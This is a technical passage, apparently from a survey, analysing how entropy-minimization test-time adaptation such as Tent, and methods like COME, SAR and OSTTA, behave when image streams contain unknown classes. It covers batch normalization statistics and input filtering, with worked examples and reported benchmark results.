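A class gains if its probability is above e^(−H), which is 0.36 here, and the push grows with the probability beyond that point. The leading class therefore gets the largest push, unless all classes are tied. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) also proves that the largest probability rises, assuming that all the others fall. The largest probability can rise without that assumption. With probabilities of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), for example, both leading classes gain and only the last loses.

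The formula does not include the true class. If the image shows an airplane, the update helps. If it shows a house number, the update makes the model more confident in the label "airplane". If it shows a cat, the update reinforces the mistake, whereas training with the label "cat" would push the three logits by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2.

Tent can nevertheless correct mistakes, because all images share the parameters γ and β. An update from clear pictures of cats can change the features of an unclear cat picture enough that the model predicts "cat" instead of "airplane". Unknown images also affect the others through these parameters.

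Some images also affect the update more than others. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the gap between the logits has size zp(1 − p), where z is the gap and p is the larger probability. This is about 0.05 at p = 0.99, 0.22 at p = 0.82 and 0.05 at p = 0.55. Images with intermediate confidence therefore affect the update most, and in an open-set stream many of them may be unknown.

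### Longer feature vectors

Ignoring any bias term, a logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the image's feature vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Tent doesn't change the last layer's weight vectors, so the model can become more confident by making feature vectors longer or by turning them toward a class's weight vector. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, which introduces the ROSETTA method, argues that entropy minimization increases confidence mainly by making feature vectors longer.

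Its evidence comes from a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C, with SVHN-C as the unknown data. Without adaptation, the average length of the feature vectors stayed stable across corruptions. With entropy minimization it kept growing for both known and unknown images, even though the loss was computed only on images that a filter had classified as known. The measurements show this growth, but the claim that length contributes more than angle is supported by the paper's argument, not by a measurement of both.

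The network's structure makes this growth easy. In a WideResNet, only a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and an averaging step lie between the last normalization layer and the classifier. Doubling γ and β in that layer therefore doubles the feature vector of every image, whether its class is known or unknown. If we again ignore biases, the logits double too, and the entropy falls for every image whose logits are not all equal. The predicted classes stay the same, so the model can lower its loss this way without improving known-class accuracy. Any gain in accuracy has to come from changes in the direction of the feature vectors.

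The effect on rejection depends on the score used to reject inputs. For example, a known image might have logits (2, 0, 0) and an unknown one (1, 0, 0), and adaptation might triple the length of both feature vectors.

| | Logits before | Largest probability | Logits after | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known image | (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 |
| Unknown image | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 |

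The gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.21 to 0.09, but the known image still ranks higher, so AUROC doesn't change. Rejection accuracy falls because a threshold of 0.7 set before adaptation would now accept the unknown image. A new threshold of 0.95 would separate the two images again, but choosing it would require knowing how far confidence had risen.

Growth in feature length can therefore explain why a fixed threshold stops working. But AUROC, which fell with Tent, falls only if some unknown images come to score higher than known images they used to score below.

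### How unknown images can overtake known ones

Tripling all the logits can sometimes reverse which of two images has the higher largest probability. An image with logits (2, 1.4, −5) has a largest probability of 0.65, and one with logits (1.2, 0, 0) has 0.62. After tripling, these become 0.86 and 0.95. As logits grow, the largest probability rises slowly when one other class is close behind, and faster when the remaining probability is spread over several more distant classes. If known images tend to have one close rival class and unknown images several distant ones, multiplying all logits by the same factor above 1 would lower the AUROC of the largest probability. It could not lower the AUROC of the largest logit, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number keeps their order.

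Shared parameters are probably a more important cause. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) works out a linear model with two classes, +1 and −1, whose logit is θ · v(x) for an image with features v(x). A step of entropy minimization on image x changes the logit of another image x′ by

ŷ C v(x) · v(x′),

where ŷ is the class predicted for x and C a positive number. The more alike the features of two images are, the more an update on one raises the model's confidence in the other.

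For example, let θ be (1, 1), with a known image at (2, 0) and an unknown one at (0, 1.5). Their logits are 2 and 1.5, so the known image ranks higher. The model then updates on a second unknown image at (1, 2), with C = 0.6. The known image's logit rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the first unknown image's by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The logits are now 3.2 and 3.3, so the unknown image ranks higher. In the standard test, half of every batch is unknown. House numbers resemble each other more than they resemble frogs or trucks, so updates on house numbers should raise confidence mostly in other house numbers.

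The formula also suggests how unknown images can harm classification. An update brings the two known classes closer together if x gets the label +1 even though its features lie, on balance, in the direction of class −1. This could easily happen with an image that belongs to neither class.

Li and Shelhamer tracked the loss on ImageNet-C while alternating runs of two batches of unknown images with batches of known ones. The loss fell by an average of 0.0182 for unknown inputs and 0.0035 for known ones. This is direct evidence that the loss changes unequally, but it is weak because the standard deviations, 0.17 and 0.26, were many times larger than the averages.

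Also, when images are corrupted, the known ones may not start out with longer feature vectors than the unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues found that known images have longer vectors, but they studied clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* used feature length as the rejection score during adaptation with ROSETTA. On Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the sequence, the AUROC was 48.25%, slightly worse than chance. The known images had started out with shorter vectors than the unknown ones, and the paper leaves the reason open.

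### New statistics and entropy minimization compared

Tent without step 4 only replaces the normalization statistics, and is a method in its own right. Comparing it with the source model and with full Tent separates the effect of replacing the statistics from the effect of step 4. The next table gives known-class accuracy followed by AUROC, in percent. The first three rows come from Gao and colleagues, who never reset the model and score rejection by energy. Energy is based on log Σ exp(z_k), which is close to the largest logit when one class dominates. The last row comes from the ROSETTA experiments, which follow the setup of Gao and colleagues.

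| Known / unknown data | Source model | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C / SVHN-C | 81.73 / 77.89 | 84.20 / 80.40 | 79.38 / 65.39 |
| CIFAR-100-C / SVHN-C | 53.25 / 60.55 | 57.16 / 72.45 | 54.74 / 65.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C / ImageNet-O-C | 22.29 / 53.79 | 37.00 / 61.06 | 28.96 / 49.78 |
| ImageNet-C / ImageNet-O-C | 28.21 / 49.63 | 43.57 / 55.89 | 45.82 / 51.34 |

New statistics improved both accuracy and AUROC on all four pairs, even though unknown inputs made up half of each batch and skewed the means and standard deviations. Adding entropy minimization then lowered AUROC on all four pairs and accuracy on three. On CIFAR-10-C, it lowered accuracy by 4.8 points and AUROC by 15, leaving the model worse than the source model on both.

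An analysis in the original Tent paper, which compared the features of the same CIFAR-100 images with and without noise, may explain the difference. New statistics moved the noisy features toward the clean ones. Tent moved them further from the clean features and closer to those of a model adapted with the true labels. New statistics thus partly restore the conditions in which the source model's rejection score worked. Entropy minimization favors features that separate the known classes, and nothing in its loss keeps unknown images apart from those classes.

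Entropy minimization harms accuracy less consistently than it harms rejection. In the ROSETTA experiments without unknown images in the stream, Tent reached 85.85% on CIFAR-10-C and 62.86% on CIFAR-100-C, well above its results in the table. On Tiny-ImageNet-C it reached only 33.13%, below the 37.00% that new statistics alone achieved with unknown images present, so long adaptation seems to be harmful there even without unknown images.

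Resetting the model also protects accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C, Li and Shelhamer's source model had almost exactly the same results as Gao and colleagues', although the two papers name different sizes of WideResNet. Tent raised accuracy by 3.5 points with Li and Shelhamer's resets, but lowered it by 2.4 points in Gao and colleagues' tests, which had no resets. AUROC fell in both cases, by 7.9 points with resets and 12.5 without.

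On ImageNet-C, the result depends heavily on the setup. The ROSETTA experiments used a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, an augmentation technique that makes networks more robust to corruption. Li and Shelhamer used a standard ResNet-50, also without resets. In their experiments, Tent reduced accuracy from the source model's 18.2% to 5.6% and AUROC from 43.5% to 42.7%.

In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) tracked such a collapse in a vision transformer as it adapted to ImageNet images with heavy artificial snow. Tent briefly improved both accuracy and the detection of unreliable predictions, but then both deteriorated. Average accuracy over the run was 10.5%, against 24.5% without adaptation. Restricting the updates to the lowest-entropy predictions didn't solve the problem.

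Entropy minimization can nonetheless help with both goals if it is applied to suitable inputs. Gao and colleagues applied it only to images that their filter classified as known, and added the marginal-entropy term. On CIFAR-10-C, this gave 85.04% accuracy and 81.80% AUROC, both slightly better than with new statistics alone. On CIFAR-100-C, it gave 59.30% accuracy and 86.09% AUROC, and the AUROC was almost 14 points higher than with new statistics alone. Because the method made both changes at once, the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

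### Sigmoid outputs

Softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so the update always has a leading class to reinforce. Li and Shelhamer tested a baseline that removes this constraint by replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, s_k = 1/(1 + exp(−z_k)), so that each class gets its own yes-or-no prediction. With logits of (−4, −4, −4), softmax gives each class a probability of one third, while the sigmoids give each about 0.02. The sigmoid outputs can therefore indicate that an image belongs to none of the classes.

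They describe the loss in words, as "sigmoid cross-entropy" in one place and "sigmoid entropy" in another. The two descriptions agree if the model's own outputs serve as the targets, because the cross-entropy of a distribution with itself is its entropy. On this reading, the loss adds up the entropies of the separate yes-or-no answers:

L = −Σ_k [s_k log s_k + (1 − s_k) log(1 − s_k)].

Its derivative with respect to z_k is −z_k s_k(1 − s_k), so gradient descent changes each logit by an amount proportional to z_k s_k(1 − s_k), which has the same sign as z_k. A class's probability therefore rises if it is above 0.5 and falls if it is below 0.5, regardless of the other classes.

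For an image with logits (1, −1, −2), the pushes are about +0.20, −0.20 and −0.21, so the probability of the first class rises and the other two fall. For an image with logits (−0.5, −1, −2), the pushes are about −0.12, −0.20 and −0.21, so all three probabilities move toward zero. With softmax, the leading class of the second image would get a push of +0.19 instead. If unknown images start with every class below 0.5, minimizing the sigmoid entropy makes them easier to reject. A known image also moves toward rejection if thick fog keeps every class below 0.5.

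Switching from softmax to sigmoid requires some retraining. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so training with it doesn't determine their absolute values, which the sigmoid uses to compute probabilities (a logit of zero becomes 0.5). Li and Shelhamer therefore retrained the last layer on the original training data before adaptation began. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the retrained model's accuracy was 93.90%, practically the same as the softmax model's 93.91%. Without retraining, it was 89.28%. Adaptation still needs no training data, but the retraining does, so someone who has only the finished model can't do it.

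The results on CIFAR-10-C are good. Each cell gives accuracy and AUROC in percent, with the model reset after each corruption.

| Unknown data | Source, softmax | Source, sigmoid | Tent, softmax | Tent, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN-C | 81.74 / 77.89 | 81.49 / 80.63 | 85.26 / 70.02 | 85.08 / 83.01 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 81.74 / 77.61 | 81.49 / 78.39 | 87.23 / 77.02 | 86.05 / 81.43 |

With SVHN-C as the unknown data, the sigmoid version of Tent has an AUROC 13 points higher than the softmax version and an accuracy 0.18 points lower. Almost 3 of the 13 points were there before adaptation. The rest arose because Tent lowered AUROC with softmax and raised it with sigmoids. The sigmoid version improved both accuracy and AUROC over its own source model for both kinds of unknown data.

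The rejection score has to suit the sigmoid outputs. Sigmoid entropy is low both when one class is clearly present and when every class is clearly absent, so it can't be used to separate confident acceptances from confident rejections. When Li and Shelhamer used entropy as the score with SVHN-C, the sigmoid version had a mixed accuracy of 61.41%, compared with 64.99% for ordinary Tent. When they used the largest probability instead, the sigmoid version had 74.78% and ordinary Tent had 62.02%.

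Accuracy fell much more on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. With ImageNet-O as the unknown data, accuracy dropped from 40.96% with ordinary Tent to 33.29% with the sigmoid version, while AUROC rose from 51.41% to 56.61%. OSCR fell from 29.23% to 24.44%, so the better ranking didn't make up for the additional mistakes.

Retraining may account for part of this loss, since the sigmoid model was already less accurate on ImageNet-C before adaptation, at 15.1% against 18.2%. The larger number of classes may also matter, because a heavily altered image is less likely to reach a probability of 0.5 for any of them. The AUROC is harder to interpret here than on CIFAR because the known images are mostly artworks and the unknown ones photographs, so a score could separate them partly by style.

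### A more cautious entropy loss

Zhang and colleagues keep the softmax model and change what its logits stand for in the loss. COME, short for "conservatively minimizing entropy", treats exp(z_k) − 1 as the amount of evidence for class k. With K classes and S = Σ exp(z_k), each class receives a belief b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1)/S, and the remainder, u = K/S, is uncertainty. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to one. The loss is the entropy of the whole list:

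H = −Σ_k b_k log b_k − u log u.

In the earlier example, the image with logits of (2, 0, 0) gets a belief of 0.68 in the first class and an uncertainty of 0.32. The image with logits of (1, 0, 0) gets a belief of 0.36 and an uncertainty of 0.64. If only the first logit can change, lowering the entropy raises that logit for the first image but reduces it for the second, which increases the second image's uncertainty. Tent would have made the model more confident about both images.

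Zhang and colleagues expected this would not be enough, because trained classifiers are often overconfident and so start with too little uncertainty. They added a constraint that keeps the uncertainty near its value in the source model. They divide the logits by the length of the logit vector, then multiply them by the same length with its gradient blocked. The gradient of an image's own loss then acts on the direction of its logit vector but not on its length.

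The constraint mattered more than the new loss. In tests on ImageNet-C without unknown images, Tent averaged 52.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for the new loss alone, 60.9% for the constraint alone, and 61.2% for both together. Combining them helped much more on the worst corruption, where accuracy rose from 10.6% to 25.5% with the constraint alone and to 51.7% with both. This fits the ROSETTA finding, since much of Tent's damage disappears once lengthening the vectors no longer lowers the loss.

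Zhang and colleagues also prove that the constraint limits the model's confidence in each image, and that the limit is lower when the source model was more uncertain. But the limit is too high to explain much of the benefit. Because uncertainty can't exceed 1, the limit is never below 0.9996 with ten classes, and it is practically 1 with ImageNet's thousand classes.

The open-set test mixed ImageNet photographs under moderate Gaussian noise with an equal number of images from one of five other collections, such as iNaturalist and Places. The network was a vision transformer, which uses layer normalization and has no batch statistics to replace, so Tent's effect here comes from entropy minimization alone. The results below are averages over the five mixtures and a stream without unknown images.

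| | Known-class accuracy | FPR95 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.4% | 66.3% |
| Tent | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| Tent with COME | 71.0% | 61.6% |

Tent improved classification but made rejection slightly worse, while COME improved both. Unlike the usual FPR95, the one used here also counts misclassified known images among those the model should reject, so a model can improve its score by detecting its own mistakes. On the stream without unknown images, where the score measures only the detection of mistakes, COME was slightly worse than Tent, at 64.7% against 63.2%. This suggests that COME's improvement in the mixtures, which reached 14 points with Places, came largely from unknown images.

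How much COME improved rejection depended on the method it modified. EATA, which selects reliable images to learn from, benefited at least as much as Tent. For CoTTA, which learns from averaged predictions, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average but FPR95 barely changed (67.3% to 67.2%). With iNaturalist as the unknown data, CoTTA's FPR95 worsened from 69.5% to 73.5%.

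## How the mix of inputs and the normalization layer change the result

In the standard test, half the images in every batch belong to unknown classes. A driving system might instead encounter no unknown objects for hours, then little else for several batches. Unknown images affect an adapting model through the gradient updates. In a network with batch normalization, they also change the batch statistics, so the prediction for a photograph of a truck can depend on the other images in its batch.

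### Why adaptation recomputes the statistics

During training, a batch normalization layer computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel over all images in a batch and all positions in each image, and it stores running averages of them. When the model uses these fixed values, its prediction for one image doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) computed the statistics from each test batch instead. It found that corruption moves the values inside a network out of the range that later layers received in training, and that recomputing the statistics largely moves them back. On CIFAR-10-C, batches of about 100 images were enough, and larger ones helped only slightly.

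The new statistics can come from images other than the ones the model is classifying. When Nado and colleagues took them from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, calibration was only marginally worse. But new statistics help only if they fit the current shift better than the stored ones. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of the ImageNet classes, the stored values still fitted well, and replacing them lowered accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32%.

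Even without unknown classes, the new statistics helped less when the data contained up to 19 kinds of corruption at once than when it contained only one, though they still beat the stored values. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) proposes a method for mixed batches and reports an accuracy about 5% above that of DeYO, the best earlier method.

### The statistics of a mixed batch

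Let q be the share of unknown images in a batch. In one channel, the known images have mean μ_k and variance σ_k², and the unknown ones have mean μ_u and variance σ_u². The mean of the whole batch is

μ = (1 − q)μ_k + qμ_u.

A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Within each group, the mean of the squares is the variance plus the squared mean, so the variance of the batch is

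σ² = (1 − q)(σ_k² + μ_k²) + q(σ_u² + μ_u²) − μ²

= (1 − q)σ_k² + qσ_u² + q(1 − q)(μ_u − μ_k)².

The last term grows with the distance between the two groups.

Suppose the known images have mean 1 and the unknown ones mean 3, both with variance 1, and half the batch is unknown. The batch then has mean 2 and variance 1 + 0.25 × (3 − 1)² = 2. The layer subtracts 2 and divides by √2, which moves the mean of the known images to (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.71, whereas it would be 0 in a batch of only known images.

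A ReLU usually comes soon after the normalization layer and sets negative values to zero. With normally distributed values, γ = 1 and β = 0, half of the known images' values pass through the ReLU when the batch contains only known images, but only 16% do in the evenly mixed batch.

| Share of unknown images | Batch mean | Batch variance | Center of known images | Center of unknown images | Known values that pass the ReLU |
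|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 50% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.38 | 1.13 | 31% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 16% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1.75 | −1.13 | 0.38 | 7% |

The more unknown images a batch contains, the less the later layers receive of the signal they learned to use for recognizing the known classes. But a mixed batch preserves the difference between known and unknown images. If the unknown images had their own batch, the layer would also give them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and in this channel they would look just like known images from an unmixed batch. Separate batches therefore preserve the signal for the known classes, but they also remove a difference that could have helped the model reject the unknown images.

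### Raising the share of unknown images

Li and Shelhamer tested a ResNet-50 with batch normalization on ImageNet-C, varying the share of unknown images from ImageNet-O-C in each batch. Of the methods in the table, OSTTA skips images on which the model's confidence has dropped, UniEnt (here built on Tent) raises the entropy of predictions on images it classifies as unknown, and SAR learns only from low-entropy predictions with stable gradients.

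| Method | Accuracy at 25% / 50% / 75% unknown | AUROC at 25% / 50% / 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2 / 18.2 / 18.2 | 43.5 / 43.5 / 43.5 |
| Tent | 7.2 / 5.6 / 4.0 | 45.2 / 42.7 / 39.2 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 / 38.3 / 35.0 | 43.8 / 43.0 / 41.9 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 / 35.5 / 32.4 | 47.2 / 50.1 / 53.6 |
| SAR | 29.6 / 26.3 / 18.4 | 41.4 / 41.1 / 43.8 |

Known-class accuracy fell for every adaptation method, but the detection metrics did not get consistently worse, contrary to the paper's text. In its reported results, UniEnt's AUROC rose by 6.4 points and its FPR95 improved from 96.9% to 92.6%. SAR's AUROC was higher at 75% than at 25%. For Tent and OSTTA, both accuracy and AUROC fell. UniEnt probably improved because it learns from unknown images what to be unsure about, so a stream with more of them gives it more to learn from.

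Most of these AUROC values are below 50%, which means the unknown image got the higher confidence score in more than half of all pairs of one known and one unknown image. UniEnt rose from slightly worse than chance to slightly better.

Too few unknown images can also be a problem. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) varied the number of unknown images from 25% to 175% of the number of known ones, using the CIFAR sets with SVHN-C. When unknown images were scarce, AUROC dropped markedly for STAMP, a method that stores reliable images and trains on them repeatedly.

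### Unknown images in batches of their own

Li and Shelhamer also tested streams without mixed batches, where each batch of known images was followed by one, two or three batches of unknown images. Most methods lost little accuracy as the number of unknown batches increased. With one, two and three unknown batches, OSTTA's accuracy was 37.8%, 36.1% and 35.1%, and UniEnt's was 35.7%, 34.1% and 32.5%. They conclude that existing methods are highly sensitive to mixed batches but largely insensitive to separate ones.

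When known and unknown images arrive in separate batches, the unknown images don't distort the normalization statistics for the known ones. Tent, for example, computes μ and σ from the current batch alone, so earlier batches of unknown images don't affect them. But the parameters γ and β carry over from batch to batch, including any changes learned from unknown images.

However, the two experiments cover different ranges. Unknown images made up 25% to 75% of the mixed batches, but 50% to 75% of the stream when there were one to three unknown batches per known batch. At equal shares, the difference in accuracy nearly disappears. Each cell gives accuracy and AUROC in percent.

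| Method | Half unknown, mixed | Half unknown, separate | Three quarters unknown, mixed | Three quarters unknown, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5.6 / 42.7 | 5.7 / 38.5 | 4.0 / 39.2 | 4.8 / 34.5 |
| OSTTA | 38.3 / 43.0 | 37.8 / 44.1 | 35.0 / 41.9 | 35.1 / 38.8 |
| UniEnt | 35.5 / 50.1 | 35.7 / 50.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 | 32.5 / 50.6 |
| SAR | 26.3 / 41.1 | 13.9 / 40.4 | 18.4 / 43.8 | 19.2 / 36.7 |

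SAR is the exception, but its accuracy in separate batches is erratic (13.9%, 21.4% and 19.2% as the runs lengthen), so the gap at one half may be due to chance. For the other three methods, the overall number of unknown images seems to affect accuracy much more than whether they share a batch with known ones.

AUROC was less stable. For seven of the eight methods and variants that use batch normalization, it was lower with three batches of unknown images in a row than with mixed batches containing the same share of unknown images. This fits the calculation above, in which normalizing unknown images separately makes them look more like known ones.

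Li and Shelhamer do not establish whether the normalization or the gradient updates explain the results for separate batches. The near-equal accuracies suggest the updates do, but they don't rule out an effect of the normalization statistics. A batch of unknown images produces an update with no known images to counterbalance it, which could cancel the benefit of unmixed statistics. The images in ImageNet-O-C are also photographs of objects under the same corruptions as the known images, so the two groups may have similar channel means. In that case, mixing them would do little damage.

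### Separating the statistics from the updates

On CIFAR-100-C, Gao and colleagues tested the method that uses new statistics but no gradient updates, while raising the number of SVHN-C images from 0.2 to 1.0 per known image, or from 17% to 50% of the stream. The method's OSCR fell from 49.91% to 47.10%. The source model's OSCR barely changed (40.00% to 39.87%), so the skewed statistics must have caused nearly all of the 2.8-point loss.

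Tent's OSCR fell by 5.5 points, from 47.68% to 42.16%. If the skewed statistics lowered Tent's score as much as they lowered the score of the method without updates, the updates account for about half of Tent's loss. This is only a rough estimate, because skewed statistics also distort the updates. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to both the statistics and the updates, and these numbers support that explanation.

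The harm from the updates depends on their size. When half the images were unknown, Tent's OSCR was 48.36% at a tenth of the usual learning rate, slightly better than with new statistics alone, but 10.60% at five times the usual rate.

The mixture formula also implies that new statistics should do the most harm when the unknown images differ most from the known ones. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports consistent results on CIFAR-100-C. New statistics lowered the known-class score from 25.30% to 21.22% when the unknown inputs were random noise. They raised it by 1.3 points with MNIST digits and by 4.3 to 6.2 points with SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet or CIFAR-10-C. These scores probably count a rejected known image as an error, as those of Li and colleagues do, so changes in how many known images were rejected may explain part of the pattern. With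 new statistics, the rejection of unknown inputs rose from 46.81% to 93.21% for MNIST but fell from 99.99% to 93.29% for noise.

### Group and layer normalization

Other normalization layers avoid mixed statistics. *Group normalization* divides the channels of a single image into groups and computes a mean and standard deviation for each group. *Layer normalization* computes them over all the channels of a single image or, in a vision transformer, of a single patch. With either layer, the other images in the batch don't affect an image's prediction until the model updates its parameters.

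Li and Shelhamer compared all three layers using SAR, whose designers advise against batch normalization. Each cell gives accuracy and AUROC in percent.

| Share of unknown images | Batch normalization, ResNet-50 | Group normalization, ResNet-50 | Layer normalization, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.6 / 41.4 | 35.3 / 51.3 | 54.4 / 69.3 |
| 50% | 26.3 / 41.1 | 30.2 / 51.7 | 53.7 / 68.5 |
| 75% | 18.4 / 43.8 | 28.7 / 52.9 | 55.6 / 71.0 |

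Accuracy fell by 11.2 points with batch normalization and 6.6 points with group normalization between the smallest and largest shares of unknown images. With layer normalization, accuracy varied by less than 2 points and was highest when 75% of the images were unknown.

The paper is inconsistent about which normalization layer is the most stable. Its analysis of this experiment identifies layer normalization, as the accuracies suggest, but its conclusion identifies group normalization. The conclusion may refer to the separate batches, where SAR with group normalization had the same accuracy (31.4%) and AUROC (47.6%) for all three run lengths. Li and Shelhamer report no such test for layer normalization.

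The comparison also changes the network along with the layer, because ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. Before any adaptation, the transformer tested by Gao and colleagues, DeiT-Base, classified 56.59% of ImageNet-C correctly with an AUROC of 56.01%, while their ResNet-50 classified 28.21% correctly with an AUROC of 49.63%. Much of the ViT's lead in the table may therefore come from the network and its training. The two ResNet-50 models are a fairer comparison, and the one with group normalization had an AUROC about 10 points higher at a share of 50%. However, these two models were also trained separately, and Li and Shelhamer don't give the unadapted accuracy of the one with group normalization.

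Some of SAR's numbers are hard to reconcile. With group normalization, its accuracy was 31.4% on a stream without unknown images, so the 35.3% in the table would mean that adding some unknown images raised accuracy by 4 points. With batch normalization and half the images unknown, the paper gives 26.3% in one place and 31.0% in another. With layer normalization, OSCR fell from 43.6% to 38.6% as the share of unknown images rose from 50% to 75%, although accuracy and AUROC both increased. For all three figures at 75% to be right, misclassified known images would have to outrank unknown ones more often than correctly classified images did (73% of the time against 69%).

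These inconsistencies also make it less certain that the updates caused the 6.6-point loss with group normalization. The table would otherwise imply this, because group normalization has no batch statistics to skew. Its AUROC was also lower in separate batches than in mixed ones (47.6% against 52.9% with three quarters unknown), which batch statistics can't explain. Either something else contributes to the lower AUROC in separate batches or the SAR runs aren't comparable.

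Gao and colleagues' experiments show the effect of layer normalization more clearly because they include the unadapted transformer. Tent raised the transformer's accuracy to 62.85% and its AUROC to 59.51%, so entropy minimization improved both without new statistics. FPR95 got slightly worse, rising from 91.55% to 93.47%. On their ResNet-50, however, adding entropy minimization to new statistics lowered AUROC by 4.6 points. Layer normalization may make entropy minimization less likely to harm the rejection of unknown classes, but other features of the transformer could also explain the difference.

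### Small batches and single images

Small batches make batch statistics unreliable even if the mix of inputs is right. If the images are independent, averaging over n images multiplies the standard deviation of a single image's average by 1/√n, which is 0.07 for a batch of 200 and 0.35 for a batch of 8. In the CIFAR-100-C tests of Gao and colleagues, updating only the statistics gave an OSCR of 46.38% with batches of 64 and 38.61% with batches of 8, just below the source model's 39.87%.

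Tent collapsed much sooner, with an OSCR of 33.27% for batches of 64, 8.10% for 32 and 0.95% for 8. The statistics can't explain most of this, since using new statistics alone still gave 45.25% at 32. Smaller batches also mean more updates on the same stream, and noisier ones. On CIFAR-10-C, Lee, Lee and Lee found that Tent's accuracy fell from 78.05% with batches of 200 to 31.63% with batches of 50, while its AUROC fell only from 67.64% to 62.38%. EATA, which learns only from selected images, lost less than half a point of accuracy.

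Several recent methods work with very few images at a time. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports that its method, TACT, reached 43.53% accuracy on ImageNet-R with one image at a time and 43.59% with batches of 64, compared with 41.83% without adaptation. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested small batches on an ImageNet-C stream in which the same 50 classes dominated throughout. Its method had an average error of 49.2% with two images per batch and 46.0% with eight, and none of the runs collapsed.

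Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, compensate for the lack of batch information by fixing a target direction for each class before any test data arrives. Their method, OriTTA, turns the features of selected images toward the direction of the predicted class and penalizes features that become too long. It also keeps one image per predicted class in memory and resets the model if its predictions on these images suggest collapse. When test images arrived one at a time, OriTTA had the highest mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C in all sixteen combinations of network, protocol and stream order.

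The figures for all three methods measure classification of known classes, so they provide little evidence about rejection. OriTTA's limit on feature length might help with rejection, because entropy minimization lengthens the features of both known and unknown images. But unknown images remain a problem even when images are processed one at a time. An unknown image can no longer skew the statistics used for other images, but if the method learns from it, that update is based on it alone.

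## Choosing which inputs to learn from

A method can keep unknown images from changing the model by leaving them out of the update. The images have no labels, so the method needs a rule, called a filter, to guess which ones to leave out. The model still predicts a class for every image, but only those that pass the filter contribute to the loss.

The simplest filter drops images whose prediction entropy is above a fixed limit. EATA sets the limit at 0.4 log C, where C is the number of known classes, and Lee, Lee and Lee use the same limit. With ten classes, it is 0.92. If the model gives one class a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is 0.94 and the filter drops the image. If the model is evenly split between "cat" and "dog", the entropy is only 0.69 and the image passes. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the limit is 2.76, so an image passes even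 if the model is evenly split among fifteen classes. An unknown animal that resembles two or three known ones can therefore easily pass the filter.

### SAR, SoTTA and OSTTA

As Li and Shelhamer describe it, SAR first drops images whose entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, then drops any of the remaining, more confident images that have unstable gradients. SAR is meant to keep adaptation reliable with small batches, several shifts at once or unequal class frequencies, so neither step is designed specifically to detect unknown classes.

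SoTTA trains on images stored in a memory, and it adds an image only if the model's largest predicted probability is high enough. This keeps out images with low-confidence predictions, but an unknown image that gets a confident prediction still enters the memory, and the model may then train on it repeatedly. Li and Shelhamer found that SoTTA's largest probabilities for unknown images were higher than those of the other methods, including Tent, which has no filter.

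OSTTA, the method of Lee and colleagues, compares two models:

1. The source model predicts a class c for the image and gives it a probability.
2. The adapted model computes its own probability for the same class c.
3. The image passes if the adapted model's probability is at least as high as the source model's.

Suppose the source model gives two images a probability of 0.6, one for "cat" and the other for "truck". If the adapted model raises "cat" to 0.7 and lowers "truck" to 0.5, OSTTA learns only from the first image. As a side effect, the rule means that OSTTA rarely learns from images whose predictions adaptation has corrected. If the source model called an image an airplane with a probability of 0.5 and the adapted model correctly calls it a cat with 0.9, the probability of "airplane" has fallen to at most 0.1, so OSTTA drops the image.

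### The wisdom of crowds

Entropy minimization pushes up the probability of each image's leading class, but an image can still lose confidence during adaptation. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the influence of all the other images, which they call the wisdom of crowds. Because all images share the updated parameters, an image loses confidence when the updates from most other images point in a different direction and outweigh its own.

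They argue that correctly classified images make up the dominant crowd. To test this, they compared the gradients of images with the same predicted class. The gradients of two correctly classified images were similar, while those of a correctly classified image and a misclassified one were less so. They also ran Tent through CIFAR-10-C fifty times without resetting the model. The model lost confidence in its original prediction for more and more images, and a growing share of these images were misclassified.

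After the fifty rounds, the change in confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 89.42%, compared with 58.29% for the adapted model's confidence alone. All of these images belonged to known classes, so the figure measures how well the filter finds mistakes, not how well it finds unknown classes. The comparison favors the filter, because fifty rounds of Tent had badly damaged the adapted model, while the change in confidence also uses the intact source model.

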